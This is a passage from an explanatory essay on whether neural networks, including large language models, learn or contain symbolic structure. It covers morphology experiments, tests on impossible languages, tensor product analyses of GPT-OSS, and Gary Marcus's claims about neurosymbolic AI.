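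As models have become more accurate, their training data has become less like a child's. On a poster about this work, Payne and Kodner put the child's input at 500 to 1,000 different words in total. The 1986 network learned from 420 verbs, which is fairly realistic. Payne and Kodner give 3,500 for Kirov and Cotterell's network (80% of 4,039 would be about 3,200), and another network learned from 46,000 German noun plurals.

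They also reject the comparison between the swings in *cling* and children's development, because the network was trained on the same verbs over and over, whereas a child keeps meeting new ones. In a 2021 study with three colleagues, Payne and Kodner trained Kirov and Cotterell's network on a steadily growing vocabulary, and it did not go through a stage of getting worse at irregular verbs.

Payne and Kodner infer that the shortcomings are "innate" to this class of models. This is plausible because the same errors persist across several designs, but the models are mostly small networks trained from scratch on word lists, so the inference may not apply to a model that learns verbs from ordinary text. *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to inconsistent training and testing methods. These inconsistencies can also affect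 criticisms of accuracy. Earlier work had reported that accuracy fell by 30% when models had to inflect unfamiliar words. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, showed that this figure was inflated because the test used in that work had also cut the number of words available for training by nearly 30%.

### Spanish verbs

About 7% of Spanish verbs have an irregular pattern that linguists call L-shaped, after the shape it makes in a table of verb forms. *Poner*, "to put", has the stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and in all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga* and *pongas*. The other present-tense forms have *pon-*, as in *pones* ("you put"). Nothing in the sound or meaning explains why "I put" should go with the subjunctive, so a learner has to learn the pattern from the forms themselves.

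In a 2015 experiment by Andrew Nevins and colleagues, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, each with a different stem, and supplied a third form. Only 33% of their choices matched the stem that the L-shaped pattern predicts. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues trained transformers on Spanish verbs and tested them on the same invented verbs. The transformers chose the predicted stem 43% to 49% of the time, depending on how common L-shaped verbs were in training.

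The transformers followed the pattern better than people did. People leaned towards the regular alternative for every invented verb, while the model trained on roughly natural proportions was almost evenly split. That model was also more likely to use the L-shaped stem when the invented verb sounded like a real L-shaped verb. No such effect was detectable in people, but the human data were much sparser, with 749 responses against about 8,000 for each type of model. Scoring the whole word instead of the stem hid the difference between people and models, with people at 22% and the models at 19% to 25%.

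Another 2026 study by the same team, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, compared five transformer designs. Three treated grammatical labels such as "first person" as an unordered set, and these learned the pattern in real verbs best when it was rare in training. On invented verbs, they used the L-shaped stem in 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms but in at most 4% of "I" forms. The other two designs used it about equally often in both. People used it more often in "I" forms (37%) than in subjunctives (27% to 29%).

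The human results in this comparison are not very reliable. The invented verbs alternated between consonants in ways that no real Spanish verb does, which may have confused people and models for different reasons. In a similar Italian experiment, where people only had to choose between two given forms, about 60% preferred the L-shaped one. People and models did differ on the Spanish test, but the human results might be very different on another test.

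### Rule or analogy in a large language model

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how GPT-J, an open large language model with six billion parameters, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* almost always take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix. The variable adjectives are a better test of whether the model uses rules or analogies, because both predict the same nouns for the regular ones.

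GPT-J's training text is public, so Hofmann and colleagues could fit two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in it. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, and the other was an analogy model, which compares a new adjective with stored examples. They gave all three models invented adjectives. The two simpler models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ish*, but the analogy model did much better for *-ive* and *-ous*. The frequency of individual words in the training text also affected GPT-J, even for the regular endings, which a general rule would not explain.

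At least for GPT-J, this fits McClelland and Patterson's account, which has a single graded mechanism, better than Pinker and Ullman's. But GPT-J still differs from people, who also form such nouns partly by analogy. People seem to go by how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J gave extra weight to words it had seen many times. GPT-J is also a small model by current standards, and the result covers only a small part of English.

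### Languages that nobody speaks

Pinker and Prince's remaining objection was that the 1986 network could easily learn patterns found in no known language, such as reversing every word. Kirov and Cotterell conceded that an encoder-decoder could probably learn such patterns too, and suggested measuring whether it took longer to learn them.

Julie Kallini and colleagues ran a test of this kind on whole sentences in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They were responding to Noam Chomsky and others, who had claimed that language models learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones. They altered about 100 million words of English in various ways and trained a separate copy of the small GPT-2 model on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and some put a marker for singular or plural exactly four words after the verb, since no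 known grammar counts words like this. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than altered versions of it. The gap was large for the shuffled versions and much smaller for those based on reversal or counting.

GPT-2's large perplexity gap between English and randomly shuffled English is less informative than its small gap between English and reversed English. Random shuffling destroys information about which word comes next, so any learner would do worse. Reversal preserves that information, because the probability of a sentence is the same whether it is calculated from the first word or from the last. A perfect predictor would therefore have equal perplexity on English and reversed English, so any difference must come from the learner.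 The linguist Tim Hunter (2025) raised a separate problem with the counting languages. Linguists contrast rules that count words with rules that refer to phrases, but Kallini's comparison language put the marker next to the verb, so it did not test that contrast.

Later studies have tested this result on more languages, with conflicting findings. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues used 12 natural languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned a real language more easily than its altered versions. It did not cleanly separate all the real languages from the impossible ones, and they concluded that its biases are like those of people but weaker. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues used similar methods with a wider set of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. Both studies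 count against the claim that GPT-2's preferences match the boundary between possible and impossible languages. They also count against the claim that it has no preferences among word orders, though Ziv and colleagues found little evidence of such preferences.

The experiment closest to the 1988 example is by Xiaoliang Luo, Ramscar and Bradley Love (2024), who trained language models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed letter by letter. The models then had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. They did as well as models trained on normal text, and both did better than human experts. Nobody has tested whether a child could learn a language like this, so Pinker and Prince's presumption about human learners remains untested. They were right about the network they criticized, and the finding now extends to far more capable models.

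## Whether successful networks contain symbols

Pinker and Prince warned that a multilayer network that mastered language might merely implement symbolic rules. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network for parts that behave like symbols and check whether changing one of them changes the output as a symbolic account predicts.

### How a list of numbers can hold a sentence

A network represents a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way to make this vector is to add up the vectors for the words, but this loses their order. Suppose the vector for *cats* is (2, 1) and the vector for *dogs* is (1, 3). The nouns add up to (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats." The verb adds the same numbers to each, so the two sentences get the same vector, which doesn't show who is chasing whom. This is the binding problem again.

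In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product representations. Each position in the sentence, or "role", gets a vector of its own, such as (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. To bind a word to a role, one multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. *Cats* as subject becomes a grid with the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and *dogs* as object becomes a grid with the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3). The code for the sentence is the sum of these grids:

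| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the words | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Adding the word–role pairs, first row | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Adding the word–role pairs, second row | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |

The second method distinguishes the sentences, and the words are easy to recover. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply each row by the subject vector, add the products, and divide by 2. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Together these form (2, 1), the vector for *cats*. Doing the same with the object vector gives (1, 3), the vector for *dogs*. A person looking at the grid would see no symbols, because both words contribute to all four numbers and no single number stands for *cats*.

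Prince himself later worked with Smolensky, and in 1993 they introduced Optimality Theory, which became one of the main theories of phonology. It grew out of the idea that a network settles into whichever state best satisfies many competing constraints. In Optimality Theory, a grammar is a ranking of constraints, and a lower-ranked constraint can be violated to satisfy a higher-ranked one. For example, the past tense of *walk* ends in a *t* sound because the constraint that neighbouring consonants match outranks the constraint that the *d* of the ending stay unchanged. The theory still uses symbols, but it replaces step-by-step rules with competition among constraints.

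### Looking inside trained networks

Smolensky had proposed a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at the same scheme through training. Smolensky is one of the four authors. Their method has three steps:

1. Guess which words (or letters) and roles the network keeps track of.
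2. Fit an equation of Smolensky's type to the network's vectors. The equation is W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the multiplication described above, and W and b stretch and shift the result.
3. Replace the network's own vectors with those from the equation, and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The equation is far simpler than the network, so it can fail, and it usually does when the guess about the roles is wrong. McCoy and colleagues first tested small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the replacement vectors produced the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every design and task. The scheme behind the 1986 past-tense network, in which a letter's role is its pair of neighbours,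 did worse, even though it allowed 729 roles and the position scheme allowed only 21.

They then examined seven large language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. They studied the vector for the period at the end of a sentence, from which a separately trained network could often reconstruct the whole sentence. For simple sentences like *The spy helped the poet*, the equation worked perfectly. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammatical structure. The vector therefore seems to hold something closer to an ordered list than to the tree structures linguists use.

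The evidence from GPT-OSS is stronger because the researchers tested the model's own answers. They replaced its vectors for the input at every layer while it solved arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar problems. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

If the model relies on these word–role pairs, changing one pair should change its output in a predictable way. Given *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*, one can subtract the code for *clever* as an adjective describing the subject and add the code for *clever* as an adjective describing the object. The model should then respond as if the input were *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*. Edits that moved an adjective had the intended effect 98% of the time when GPT-OSS was changing sentences from past to present tense. Across 31 types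 of edit in all the tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

A network could pass these tests by storing "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues omitted certain pairs when they fitted the equation. For example, they might fit it without any sentences where *scientist* was a subject, then use it to predict the model's vectors for such sentences. If the model stored the pairs as unrelated items, the equation would do no better than chance. For a sentence with three unfamiliar pairs, it would put all three words in the right places one time in six. The equation did much better than that for all seven language models, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

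This does not show that the models can use a word in a role it never had in their training. The missing pairs were left out only when the equation was fitted, and GPT-OSS had no doubt been trained on many sentences with *scientist* as the subject. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a coauthor of McCoy's, had found that networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly codes only for combinations that appear in training. If so, a network can contain symbols and still fail in the way Marcus described in 1998.

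### Approximate symbols

These results count against eliminative connectionism, which expected networks to make symbols unnecessary. They also favor Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 explanation of systematicity, since GPT-OSS handles related sentences by reusing the same parts. But the study examines how networks store sentences and does not show how they compute with what they store, so nobody has yet used this method to find "add *-ed* to the stem" as a rule inside a language model.

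McCoy and colleagues also reject the strict implementational view. They prefer what Smolensky called limitivism, which holds that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully are. This view resembles the middle category in which Pinker and Prince put the 1986 network.

One reason McCoy and colleagues give is that only 90.3% of the edits worked. This is weak evidence, because an edit can also fail when the researchers have guessed the roles slightly wrong. Their better evidence comes from the network that reconstructed sentences from the vector for the period. It got 71% of the complicated sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, and 96% from the equation's vectors, which it had never seen in training. They conclude that the equation supplies a clean version of a structure that is noisy in the model. But the vector for a period probably has other uses,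 such as helping to predict the next sentence, and some of what looks like noise may be information that the equation leaves out. In that case, the symbols could be exact but share the vector with other information.

A year earlier, McCoy and four other researchers had made a rather different argument. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), they point out that psychologists never observed symbols in the mind directly, but inferred them from what people can do, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing sentences nobody has said before and learning from a few examples. Networks can now do all of these to some degree. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. People are also less systematic than the classical theory implies. Like language models,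 they judge the logic of an argument less well when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind. They propose that symbolic theories describe the problem a mind has to solve, and networks describe how it solves the problem. Grammar would then specify what a speaker has to get right, without describing anything in the speaker's head.

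The 2026 results weaken this argument, which depends on networks having the abilities without the symbols. If networks turn out to contain something close to symbols, the old inference from the abilities to the symbols was fairly good. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for this outcome, since they treated the inner workings of networks as an open question and expected the truth to lie between the two extremes.

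### Built in or learned

Most people in this dispute now agree that an intelligent system needs to handle symbols, but they disagree about whether that ability has to be built in. In 2019 the linguist Joe Pater called for closer cooperation between generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, and neural-network research. Iris Berent and Marcus replied in the same journal, *Language*, that this overlooked a basic disagreement. Linguists assume that mental representations have parts and that mental operations depend on how the parts fit together, and most connectionist models, they said, contradict both assumptions. They argued that either those models are right and linguistics needs a radical revision, or the field needs other models that have structured representations.

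The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Marcus's general position in a 2022 essay, "What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence". They accepted that manipulating symbols is important, but questioned whether the ability must be built in from the start or whether a network can learn it. They thought language models had begun to show that a network can.

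Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop back-propagation, went further, telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" (quoted in Marcus 2025, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*). He pointed out that the largest language model of the time was still far smaller than the brain. He also said that the brain contains large vectors of neural activity, and that people who expected to find symbols there were mistaken. But vectors don't rule out symbols, since Smolensky's scheme shows that a vector can have symbolic structure.

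The findings of McCoy and colleagues favor Browning and LeCun on the question of origins, since nobody gave these networks words, roles or a way of binding them. The transformer arguably has part of the answer built in, because it can use information at one position in a text to look up information at another. Griffiths and colleagues themselves compare this to a computer program looking up an address in memory. But in the experiments with lists of letters, the same structure appeared in older designs without this mechanism.

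It is much less clear that children could learn symbols the same way. Language models learn from trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that smaller amount are noticeably worse at language. The models also learn from text that people wrote, and if people think in symbols, their text will reflect this. Children would hear such sentences too, but far fewer of them, so they may need some innate structure to learn symbols.

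Pinker drew a similar contrast in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* in 2023. He was impressed that ChatGPT wrote plausible, well-organized prose without explicitly represented facts or goals, which people might have thought it would need. But he called it an alien intelligence that works differently from the human mind, and said that people do not need half a trillion words of text to speak. He calculated that hearing that many would take 15,000 years. His comment about explicit facts is compatible with what McCoy and colleagues later found, because the structure in their networks is implicit.

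### Marcus's claims of vindication

Since 2025 Marcus has argued that the AI industry has proved him right by adopting neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic machinery. His examples involve symbols in different places, and what each example implies for the 1988 debate depends on where the symbols are.

| Where the symbols are | Example | How they got there |
| --- | --- | --- |
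| Inside the network | Word–role pairs in GPT-OSS | Training |
| In the network's written output | GPT-6 Astra's notes on a game | The network writes them |
| In external tools | Python, Lean, the program around Claude Code | Programmers wrote them |

The July 2025 essay was about external tools. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could write and run Python programs, and Marcus counts Python as symbolic. The best-known objection to the essay came from a commenter using the name ACCount36, who called it a surrender in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the Hacker News forum. If giving a language model Python is a victory for Marcus, the commenter wrote, then AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another commenter, xrd, replied that leading researchers had spent years denying that networks needed such help.

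Marcus correctly describes what he recommended. His 2018 critique called deep learning one tool among many and said there was no need to abandon it. Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that he saw the new tools as "absolute vindication" of his view that neurosymbolic methods had to be part of the solution. Hinton's 2020 remark also shows that Marcus was arguing against a real position.

But a network's use of Python is not evidence for the theory in *The Algebraic Mind*, which was about operations over variables in the mind itself, just as a person's use of a calculator is not evidence that the brain contains one. If anything, the example counts against the theory, because to write a working program a network has to introduce names, keep track of what each one stands for and use them consistently, which is much of what Marcus had said ordinary networks could not learn to do.

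Marcus's claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a similar weakness. Anthropic accidentally released the tool's source code in March 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line section of the code with 486 branch points, which he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But nearly all software consists of conditions and branches, and counting them doesn't show how much they contribute. Measuring their contribution would require running the same network with and without the surrounding program.

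Marcus also uses the term "neurosymbolic" very broadly. He told Communications of the ACM that it applies to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although a neural network does most of the work in it. AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad problems by combining a language model with a program for logical deduction, is a clearer case, and Scientific American also gives it as an example. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another clearer case. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, credits the mathematician's guidance, the proof checker Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. In such cases the external machinery guarantees that each step is correct, which the network cannot reliably do for itself.

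His most interesting example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, an organization that runs reasoning tests, had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose workings a player has to discover. Astra kept compact notes as it played. In one environment it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and identified what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

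Astra scored 63% on this test, and 99% when ARC Prize ran it through a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. This is close to the comparison missing for Claude Code, and the large difference supports Marcus's view that the surrounding software matters a great deal. How far it supports symbolic AI depends on what the harness does. A harness that works out the rules of the game would be a symbolic reasoner, but one that only saves the model's own notes between moves would just be storing information.

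The notes fit Browning and LeCun's position at least as well as they fit Marcus's. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a network learned to write them, and no programmer supplied the categories "hub" and "length". Marcus accepts that little is known about how Astra works, and calls the robustness of its symbolic models the key question. In 2022 he offered a bet, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that GPT-4 would still make many errors in physical and causal reasoning if it had "basically the same architecture but with more data". OpenAI has not said how much of Astra's architecture is new, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra vindicates that kind of prediction.
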